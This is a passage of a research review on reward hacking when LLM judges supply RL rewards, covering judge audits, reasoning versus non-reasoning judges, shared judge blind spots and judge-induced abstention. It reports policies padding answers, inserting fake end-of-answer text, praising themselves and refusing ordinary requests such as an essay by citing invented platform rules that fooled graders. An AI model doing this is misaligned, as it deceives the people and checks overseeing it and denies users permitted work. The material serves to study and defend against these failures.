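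The explanation is plausible, but the easy and hard prompts also came from different mixes of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on prompts from a single source. They also left out prompts that the policy solved in three or four of eight attempts, which give GRPO its strongest signal. The formula suggests that these prompts should be safer than hard ones, but the study did not test this.

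### An audit before training

The study suggests a procedure a team could follow with its own policy and judge. The sample sizes come from Lyu and colleagues, whose audits took about 12 hours on one small GPU.

1. List the patterns to test. Published lists are a start, and reading wrong answers that the judge accepted will suggest more. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates wrong answers automatically and compares the verdicts of a checking program with those of a stricter one. Every answer that only the first program accepts is a possible loophole. With deliberately faulty checkers for mathematics and tool calls, a search that saw only the rewards found a loophole within four tries every time.

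2. Measure the judge's false-positive rate for each pattern on about 470 problems, with the same prompt and settings as in training. For 14 patterns, this takes about 6,600 calls to the judge. The margin of error is at most 4.5 percentage points, and if the judge never accepts a pattern, its true rate is probably below 0.6%. Each exact wording needs its own test, because the rate for one wording differed from the average for its type by up to 67 points. Unreadable answers also need a separate count. One program that Ray tested accepted none of 80 bad answers, but only because it could not parse any of them.

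3. Sample the starting policy 16 times on each of 250 training prompts and count the patterns. These 4,000 answers are about 5% of the rollouts in one of the study's runs. If a pattern never appears, its true rate is probably below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to 0.19 at 256 rollouts per step.

4. Have the judge score the same 4,000 answers, and work out its acceptance rate separately for easy and hard prompts. A pattern that it accepts less often than the average answer is unlikely to spread at first.

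5. Calculate each exposure and rank the patterns. In the main runs on hard prompts, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 13 runs where the top exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight where it was lower. Other teams should not adopt 1.92 as a safety limit, since it depends on the length of the run and the training settings. If the timing formula held for a run of 1,000 steps, an exposure of about 0.3 would be enough.

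6. Fix the worst loopholes and repeat the audit, since the policy may move to the next pattern. The new tests should include correct answers, because stricter checks can reject valid ones, as Ray warns.

The easiest fix is a rule that rejects a known pattern. Another option is a judge trained to give its verdict without reasoning first. Huang and colleagues trained a policy with one such judge, xVerify-3B, and the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Lyu and colleagues found that a smaller version accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems.

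Developers can also retrain the judge on the tricks they find. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining reduced the average number of bad answers accepted during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But a new search still found tricks that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### What the audit can miss

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with planted pairs, the other pattern later took over, although its exposure before training was at most 1.46. In one case, the judge accepted a lone symbol 69% of the time and a stock opening phrase 86% of the time. The symbol spread first because the policy produced it more often. Once symbols filled most groups, the average acceptance rate was close to 69%, so the opening phrase had a positive advantage and replaced them. A pattern with a high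 false-positive rate can therefore take over later even if its exposure is low at the start.

The sample of 4,000 answers is also too small to measure very rare behaviour. At the rate Lyu and colleagues observed before planting, it would contain on average fewer than one answer showing any of the 14 patterns. Their unplanted control runs stayed free of exploits for 300 steps, but the larger policy that Huang and colleagues trained found its exploits unaided at around step 450. Finding none of the patterns in the sample is therefore only weak evidence that a long run or a more capable policy will not exploit the judge.

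A fixed list of exploits can miss ones nobody has thought of. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to put increasingly complicated code into its actions until the judge accepted them by mistake. Adding a general check on style stopped this. Lyu and colleagues' detectors would also miss a trick attached to a real attempt at the problem, because they counted only answers that consisted mainly of the trick. Egashira and colleagues found that rare triggers can spread if they tend to accompany correct answers, since training reinforces both together.

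All the evidence for exposure comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, planted patterns, and mathematics problems with reference answers. In that setting, an answer that is only a symbol is wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it. The padding in OpenAI's medical project is harder to audit because a padded answer may be partly right and earn partial credit. A team could score the same answers with and without padding and use the average increase in score instead of the false-positive rate, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this measure.

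## Reasoning and non-reasoning judges compared over full training runs

An audit before training gives little idea of how a judge will perform after hundreds of training steps, so comparing judges requires full training runs. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale reported such runs in March 2026. Some of their judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The tasks were general chatbot requests with no answer key, such as writing an essay.

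### A strong model as the standard

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to tell whether a policy's true quality is falling. Paying people to rate answers throughout many runs would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by treating one large reward model's scores as the true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the policies' scores from the large one.

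The large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the score peaked later and higher. Adding a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a reward model.

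Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, set to high reasoning effort, as the standard judge. AWS used the same model to judge its contract reviews. The standard judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues trained the other judges by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scored answers. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the standard judge's reasoning and score, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the standard judge's. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted output.

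These judges then provided the rewards for training three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. At intervals, the training judge and the standard judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

### Agreement before training

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the standard judge on 738 held-out answers. Fine-tuning greatly improved agreement, from 0.42 to 0.88 for the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges had similar scores. The table shows these scores alongside what later happened to the policies.

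| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement (alpha) | Standard judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.851 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Fell |
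| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 0.860 | Mixed, lower on average than with high effort |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 0.799 | Fell |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced policies that hacked the reward. The agreement scores of two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than 0.01, but training with them led to opposite results.

Agreement was a poor guide, probably because the test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data and were unlike the answers the policies later learned to write.

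### Training with non-reasoning judges

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge. By then their scores from the standard judge had dropped sharply, whatever the training judge's size. Larger training judges generally delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, as larger reward models had for Gao and colleagues. A larger judge can therefore make a longer run worthwhile, but developers can't tell when to stop if they see only the training judge's score.

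Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with their largest non-reasoning judge. One was a KL penalty, tested on the Llama policy at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy hacked the reward at every weight, even at 0.1, which is more than twice the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*.

The other remedy was a rubric for each prompt, written by the standard judge. The rubrics raised the original judge's agreement from 0.42 to 0.61, but they added only 0.02 after fine-tuning, and the policies still hacked the reward. Gunjal and colleagues got gains from rubrics, but their training judge also scored the final tests, so their results don't contradict this.

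### Training with reasoning judges

The runs with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges initially looked successful. The training judges' scores rose almost to the maximum. The standard judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues found the reason by reading the answers. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse requests. It wrote that the platform's rules forbade the task and added text that made the answer appear to end. It then wrote what looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal, along with an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

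In one example, a user asked for an essay on habits that help people succeed. The policy refused, citing an invented rule. The standard judge treated the rule as genuine, reasoned that refusing was correct and scored the answer 9. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected.

Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early experiments, so the judge's prompt already marked the beginning and end of each answer and told the judge to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it. They then changed the prompt's format and content to target the new strategy, and put further rules in the system prompt, which models learn to treat as more authoritative. The standard judge still failed to detect the trick. Naming a trick in the rubric had worked in *AdvancedIF*, but there the policy had merely claimed to have followed all the instructions.

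The trained Llama policy also scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The judge here was GPT-4.1, which was not used in the policy's training. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 "hard prompts" on subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. The table shows style-adjusted scores, including those of a second Llama policy trained with a pairwise judge. The other models date from 2025.

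| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On creative writing, GPT-4.1 rated the answers of a small model that had learned to refuse requests well above GPT-4.1's own. The Qwen policies did not score as high, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

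### Imitation and reasoning effort

Gupta and Joshi interpret these results as reward hacking that moved to the standard judge. The other runs with reasoning judges support this interpretation. Liu and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning alone to match the standard judge's scores without access to its reasoning. Policies trained with these judges got high scores from them but falling scores from the standard judge, as did policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

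The amount of reasoning also affected the results. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that the standard judge had written at low, medium and high effort. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively, before giving a score. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely. The medium-effort judge did better, especially with the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average its policies scored lower than those trained with the high-effort judge.

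Imitating long reasoning did not always help. The standard judge's scores peaked higher with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size and then fell, though by less. When the original Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, its own scores rose quickly while the standard judge's scores improved little.

The high scores from the standard judge therefore depended on close imitation of that judge, and reasoning alone was not enough. A judge that learns another model's reasoning may judge better, but it may also learn that model's mistakes. Both effects could have contributed, since the better imitators also agreed more closely with the standard judge. But an unjustified refusal is a bad answer to a request for an essay, so the final high scores must largely reflect shared mistakes.

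A check with the standard judge is therefore least useful when the judge supplying the reward closely imitates it. The standard judge's falling scores revealed the hacking when a non-reasoning judge supplied the reward, but its scores rose steadily when a close imitation did, so the hacking went undetected. Developers could easily create this situation by training a small, cheap judge on a large model's verdicts and then using the large model for the final evaluation.

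### Pairwise judges

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges and the Llama policy. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. After fine-tuning, the non-reasoning judge agreed with the standard judge on 90.0% of comparisons and the reasoning judge on 94.8%.

The result was the same as with pointwise judges. Training with the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that the standard judge rated highly. That policy also misled the judges by inserting text that imitated the end of a document, repeatedly praising its own answer and adding requirements that the user had never made. Its answer met these requirements, which gave the judge a reason to mark down the other answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as genuine.

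This trick worked on both hard prompts and creative writing. Without the adjustment for style, the policy scored 97.2% and 99.2%. Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training, so Liu and colleagues did not run it on a larger scale.

### Weaknesses that judges share

OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two models may share weaknesses. Arena-Hard's other default judge is Gemini 2.5, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its clearer version numbers make results easier to reproduce. Their benchmark results therefore do not show whether a judge from another company would have detected the trick.

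Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested several companies' models on grade-school mathematics. A Qwen3-4B policy judged its own answers, without a reference, and learned to prefer the ones it accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other models then judged the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted.

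| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |

The last three judges all accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after training, even though it had never trained against them. The increase was smallest for Llama. Requiring Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama to agree helped only partly. However, these judges already accepted many wrong answers before training, and Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the policy's reasoning. With normal reasoning, the policy was right 84% of the time, and the gap between its acceptance rate and its accuracy was only about 9 percentage points after training.

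Zhou also found that making the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's answer reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the answer. This suggests that when a judge reasons after reading an answer, its reasoning may just justify that answer. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match exactly.

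Most open-ended tasks don't have such an answer. For hard prompts, Arena-Hard does instruct the judge to write its own answer first, but the policy trained with a pairwise judge still scored 86.2%. A judge can still settle some questions in advance, such as whether the user's request alone would justify a refusal. A program could then compare that decision with what the policy did. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

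### Larger judges and larger policies

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of judge size with 12 policy-judge pairs, again on grade-school mathematics. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning or seeing a reference. Wang measured how far each judge's false-positive rate rose during training as a share of the largest possible rise, so an increase from 20% to 60% counts as half. The table gives the results for the smaller policy late in training.

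| Judge family | Smallest judge | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 97.5% (1.5B) | 37.4% (7B) |
| Llama 3 | 83.4% (3B) | 67.3% (8B) |
| OLMo 2 | 98.9% (1B) | 85.3% (7B) |

Larger judges did better within each family, which agrees with the earlier studies. The differences between families were also large. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did worse than the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, so size is a poor guide to judge quality when comparing models from different developers.

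Before training, Wang also tested how reliably each judge scored the starting policy's right answers above its wrong ones. Judges that did better on this test generally accepted fewer wrong answers late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned judges had similar agreement scores measured on other models' answers. Testing a judge on the policy's own answers seems more useful, although Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned mathematics judge was both more accurate and easier to exploit than the original.

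None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on test problems by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore caused the lack of progress, at least for the larger policy.

There is less evidence about judge size on open-ended tasks. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) trained policies on creative writing with models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The size of the model that supplied the reward mattered most, even when that model was already much larger than the policy.

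Much larger policies also hack judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall. When the judge was even weaker, the policy hacked it faster.

Kenton and colleagues slowed the hacking by also training the policy to act as a critic. Before the judge decided, the critic argued that the solution was wrong, and it earned more reward when the judge agreed. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7% and lasted for many more steps. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. The critic needed a word limit because in early experiments it won almost every time by writing longer criticisms.

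### How far the results apply

None of these later studies repeats the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning judges on open-ended tasks. The evidence from that comparison is limited to policies with at most 8 billion parameters and a single standard judge. No people rated the answers systematically. The 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected came from one policy, so it is unclear how common the refusal strategy would be with other models.

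Many commercial projects would also stop long before this strategy appeared. Liu and colleagues used batches of at least 1,024 rollouts, so 700 steps required more than 700,000, while AWS's contract project used 33,024 in total. But problems can appear in short runs too, as when the policy in OpenAI's medical project began padding its answers. A policy that is more capable at the start might also learn elaborate tricks sooner.

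### Choosing a judge and checking its results

These studies support using a large judge that reasons at length, if the developer can afford one. Developers should compare candidate judges on answers from their own policy, since neither size nor agreement on a general test set is a reliable guide. They should also expect even a good judge to fail if training continues long enough.

A second judge is still worth using, but a drop in its score is more informative than a rise. If its score falls while the training judge's score rises, the developer has good reason to stop and investigate. If both rise, the policy may be improving, or it may have found a weakness that the judges share. Using a stronger second judge cannot rule out a shared weakness, as the results with gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 showed.

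A second judge from another company, with no role in training the first, should reduce the overlap. Asking a different question can also help. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges that preferred the untrained model were the ones without a rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that they did so on 78.4% of prompts.

People also need to read the policy's answers, ideally at every checkpoint that might become the final model. A small random sample is enough to catch a strategy as common as the refusals. With 30 answers, the chance of missing a strategy is 4% if it appears in one in ten answers, but 74% if it appears in one in a hundred.

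The readers should know the task and the product's real rules so that they can recognise an invented rule. They also need to check facts, not just give an overall impression, because people can be misled too. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhou, found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them.

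## Judge errors about a whole category of questions

In most of the judge errors described so far, the judge accepts bad answers and the policy learns to produce them. Judges also reject good answers, which often does less harm. In the arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues, the policy stopped using a format that the checker wrongly rejected. But if the rejected answers all concern one kind of question, the policy may stop answering those questions altogether. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs.

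### Answering or abstaining

The policy had to answer a short factual question from memory or reply "I don't know". It earned a reward of 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". (A grader here is any source of reward, including an answer key.) If the grader accepts an answer with probability $p$, answering earns $p$ on average, so it earns more than "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 0.5.

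*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general version of this rule. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, then answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above $t$. At $t = 0.5$, the three rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to each and halving the result gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are the same for both sets.

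Yue and Vance trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for 120 GRPO steps per run. Each run used 750 questions from one of three public datasets for training and about 750 other questions for testing. The graders included the answer key, five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a judge that saw the reference answer. Yue and Vance planted errors in other graders.

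### Setting a judge's strictness

Each of the five smaller judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the grader accepted the answer if this probability exceeded a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted about half of Llama's wrong answers on PopQA, one of the three datasets, and Llama then learned to answer almost everything. A developer who wants the policy to abstain when unsure therefore has to make the judge stricter.

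Two other approaches worked poorly. The judge gave nearly the same verdicts when told to accept only answers it was certain of. The other approach raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85 and used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The Qwen policy trained this way with the judge gave twice as many wrong answers as the one trained with the answer key at the same reward for "I don't know".

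Raising the threshold works, but it also rejects many right answers. About 83% of Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions were right. A grader that accepts only 37% of all answers must therefore reject at least 55% of the right ones ($1 - 0.37/0.83$), even if every answer it accepts is right. Which right answers are rejected depends on the judge.

### Eleven rejected answers

The PopQA training set included 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being correct, below the threshold of about 98%.

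Yue and Vance tested what the policy learned from this by writing questions about the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it replied "I don't know" to 98% of the former-state questions it had answered correctly, but to only 1% of the present-day ones. For example, it replied "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Yugoslavia but still named Kazakhstan's.

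The table shows what happened to Llama as the Qwen judge became stricter. The true reward (0 to 100) is the training reward recalculated with correct verdicts.

| Threshold | Right training answers rejected | Wrong training answers accepted | Abstains on new questions | True reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
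| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

The second row is the most worrying for a developer, because the policy has already lost 42% of the category on average (10% to 68% in single runs) at a threshold that looks like a good choice. The judge accepts about as many answers as the answer key does, and the policy gives a third as many wrong answers as at the default threshold, with almost the same true reward.

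Strictness alone explains part of the loss at the highest threshold. Yue and Vance graded with the answer key but rejected enough right answers at random that the policy abstained as often as it did with the strict judges. At the highest threshold, Llama then refused about half of the former-state capitals. At the second threshold, it lost only 4% to 5% of them with random rejections, so nearly all of the loss there comes from which answers the judge rejects.

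### Changing only twelve verdicts

The judge's verdicts on other questions could also have contributed. Yue and Vance therefore copied the rejections of another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12 former-state answers. They trained each policy twice with each version of the grader.

| Former-state answers rejected, of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
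|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The 31% is the average of two runs, at 9% and 54%. A second experiment copied the Qwen judge at the more lenient threshold of 0.80 and gave a clearer result. Llama refused 5% of the known former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Each condition had three runs, and the ranges for the two conditions did not overlap.

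The reward for abstaining helps explain why so few verdicts matter. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training there can only stall, because all the rewards in a group are equal. Rewarding "I don't know" can make them unequal. If the judge rejects seven answers and the eighth rollout abstains, the abstention has an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single right answer among eight would have.

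The threshold of 0.5 may also explain why the policies treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted 13% to 45% of right answers about former states and 54% to 92% of those about present-day states, so answering was worthwhile only for present-day states. This can't be the full explanation, since a simple rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

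The policy could still produce the capitals after training. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar replies during generation, the trained Llama model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. This result depends partly on a strong KL penalty (weight 0.2). In two runs without the penalty, Llama's accuracy fell by half.

### What carries over to new questions

Wrong verdicts on individual answers had little effect beyond the training questions. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a rule that no policy could detect. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorised which wrong answer the grader would accept for each training question.

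The same was true of correct verdicts. Training with a grader that has the correct answers might help a policy identify which of its own answers are reliable. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained model, which answered every question 32 times and abstained on the questions where its answers agreed least. Both abstained equally often, which matters because a model can raise its accuracy just by answering fewer questions, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains.

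Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this simple rule on average. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw references scored 1.0 above, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. These graders corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than a grader that had no knowledge of the answers. Training still saved computation, because the trained policy generates one answer per question instead of 32.

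For several kinds of error, the next table shows the effect on new questions divided by the effect on training questions. A value of 0 means that the error did not carry over to new questions, and 1 means that it carried over in full.

| Grader's error | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers, as strict judges do | 0.17–0.27 |
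| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

Judge errors carry over to new questions when they depend on something the policy can recognise in the question or in its own answer. Padding and stock phrases, described earlier, fit this pattern because a policy can add them to any answer. A judge's preference for a particular form of answer can also improve answers. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering one dataset's questions in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became right.

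### Why overall scores missed the loss

A small category has little effect on an average. In the ordinary PopQA test of 750 questions, Llama knew the answers to only 11 questions about capitals of former states. Refusing all 11 would raise the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower the true reward by about 0.7 points, since each refusal earns 0.5 instead of 1. Differences between training runs could easily hide such changes.

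The strict judges also moved refusals from some categories to others. Across all datasets, their policies refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. In the lenient-threshold experiment, the policy that lost the category abstained slightly less overall than the one that kept it (6% against 8%).

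### Why a vote of five judges did not help

A majority vote corrects an error only if most of the judges don't share it. When any one of four strict judges rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance took a majority vote of all five judges at the same overall strictness, and the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. Llama then refused to give 95% of the known former-state capitals, and Qwen refused to give 85%.

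Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, offers a way to measure this overlap. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

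Judges also share errors when grading with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. The language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The tests included HealthBench, where doctors' agreement makes unclear labels an unlikely explanation for most of the errors examined.

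*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that judges recognised over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones, and proposed letting a minority of judges veto an answer. A veto reduces false acceptances but adds false rejections, and false rejections caused the loss here. A looser majority vote might work better. Yue and Vance found one that accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle setting but rejected only two to four of the 12 former-state answers, while the single judges rejected four to eight. They did not train a policy with this voting rule.

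### Rewarding agreement with the untrained model

Since the graders' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried training without a judge or an answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

On average, policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). Llama refused 11% of the known former-state capitals and Qwen refused 9%, compared with 98% and 82% when trained with the strict Qwen judge. Policies trained with more knowledgeable graders still scored somewhat higher, by 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 points with the judge that had references.

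The method failed for one of the six combinations of policy and dataset, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong: the model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss it. This failure was of the first kind. Qwen was overconfident on that dataset, and answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 votes solved the problem, but labelled answers were needed to find that cut-off.

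It also matters that the votes came from the untrained model. *TTRL* (2025) had already used majority answers as a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the current policy keeps supplying the votes. On a large set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The policy had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed that its votes agreed. Fixed votes from the untrained model kept training stable.

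For open-ended tasks, the main difficulty is deciding when two answers agree. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how close each answer's meaning was to the others, and generally produced better translations and summaries than self-judging did. But similar answers may all leave out the same information. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on HealthBench. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the test's own prompts and, except in the last row, did not show the model the official criteria.

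| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.3 |
| Agreement on the main recommendation | 34.3 |
| Agreement on separate claims | 43.7 |
| Rubrics the model wrote and revised itself | 49.8 |
| Larger judge with the official rubrics | 56.1 |

The reward in the third row gives an answer credit for including claims that at least half of the sampled answers support. In contract review, an answer would earn nothing for reporting a fault that the model notices in only 30% of its reviews, even if it were the most serious fault in the contract. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of completeness, though it may be useful for short factual parts of a task.

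### Checking a judge and a policy by category

Developers can look for this problem before training by counting how many right answers the judge rejects in each category. They should use the judge's training threshold and, if possible, the untrained policy's answers to the training prompts, because the judge's verdicts on those answers are the ones that harm the policy. In the capitals experiments, the policy lost up to 12% of the category when the judge rejected at most two of the 12 answers, and 28% to 98% when it rejected seven or more. A category with an unusually high share of rejections deserves attention even if it contains only a dozen prompts, but the figures from these experiments are not general safety limits.

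Ideally, the count uses answers that experts have confirmed. For factual questions, Yue and Vance used a substitute that is easier to get, answers that the untrained model gave at least 31 times out of 32. About nine in ten of these were right, and ranking the question types by risk with them gave nearly the same order as with confirmed answers. The check also pointed to a second risky category, questions asking which country a place is in. On new questions of this type, the policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% (Llama) and 52% (Qwen) of those they had confidently answered correctly before training, compared with 3% and 4% after training with the answer key.

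The check predicted the order of losses moderately well with strict judges (rank correlation 0.65 for Llama) but hardly at all at the lenient threshold of 0.80 (0.14). A low rejection rate for a broad category can also hide a high rate within part of it. Questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate of the ten types compared, because most were about familiar countries. Developers should therefore read the rejected answers and look for shared features, as well as counting rejections by existing label.

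If a category looks risky, correcting the judge's verdicts on it by hand may be enough, since changing 12 verdicts prevented most of the loss. Giving the judge reference answers also helped at the default threshold, where neither policy refused any known capitals, but the same judge still caused losses at the strictest setting.

After training, developers should take the held-out questions that the baseline answered correctly and count, for each category, how many the trained policy now refuses or gets wrong. Small categories need extra test questions. If a category has 20 questions that the baseline answered correctly, a policy that now fails on a fifth of such questions has about a 1% chance of answering all 20 correctly ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$).

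### From short answers to contract review

In contract review, the categories could be types of clause, such as liability, termination or data protection. The policy can leave a clause out of its review, although it has no "I don't know" option. Under AWS's averaging formula, dropping any comment that scores below the review's average already raises the reward. If the judge consistently gave sound comments on data protection lower scores than sound comments on other clauses, the policy could learn to leave data protection out of every review.

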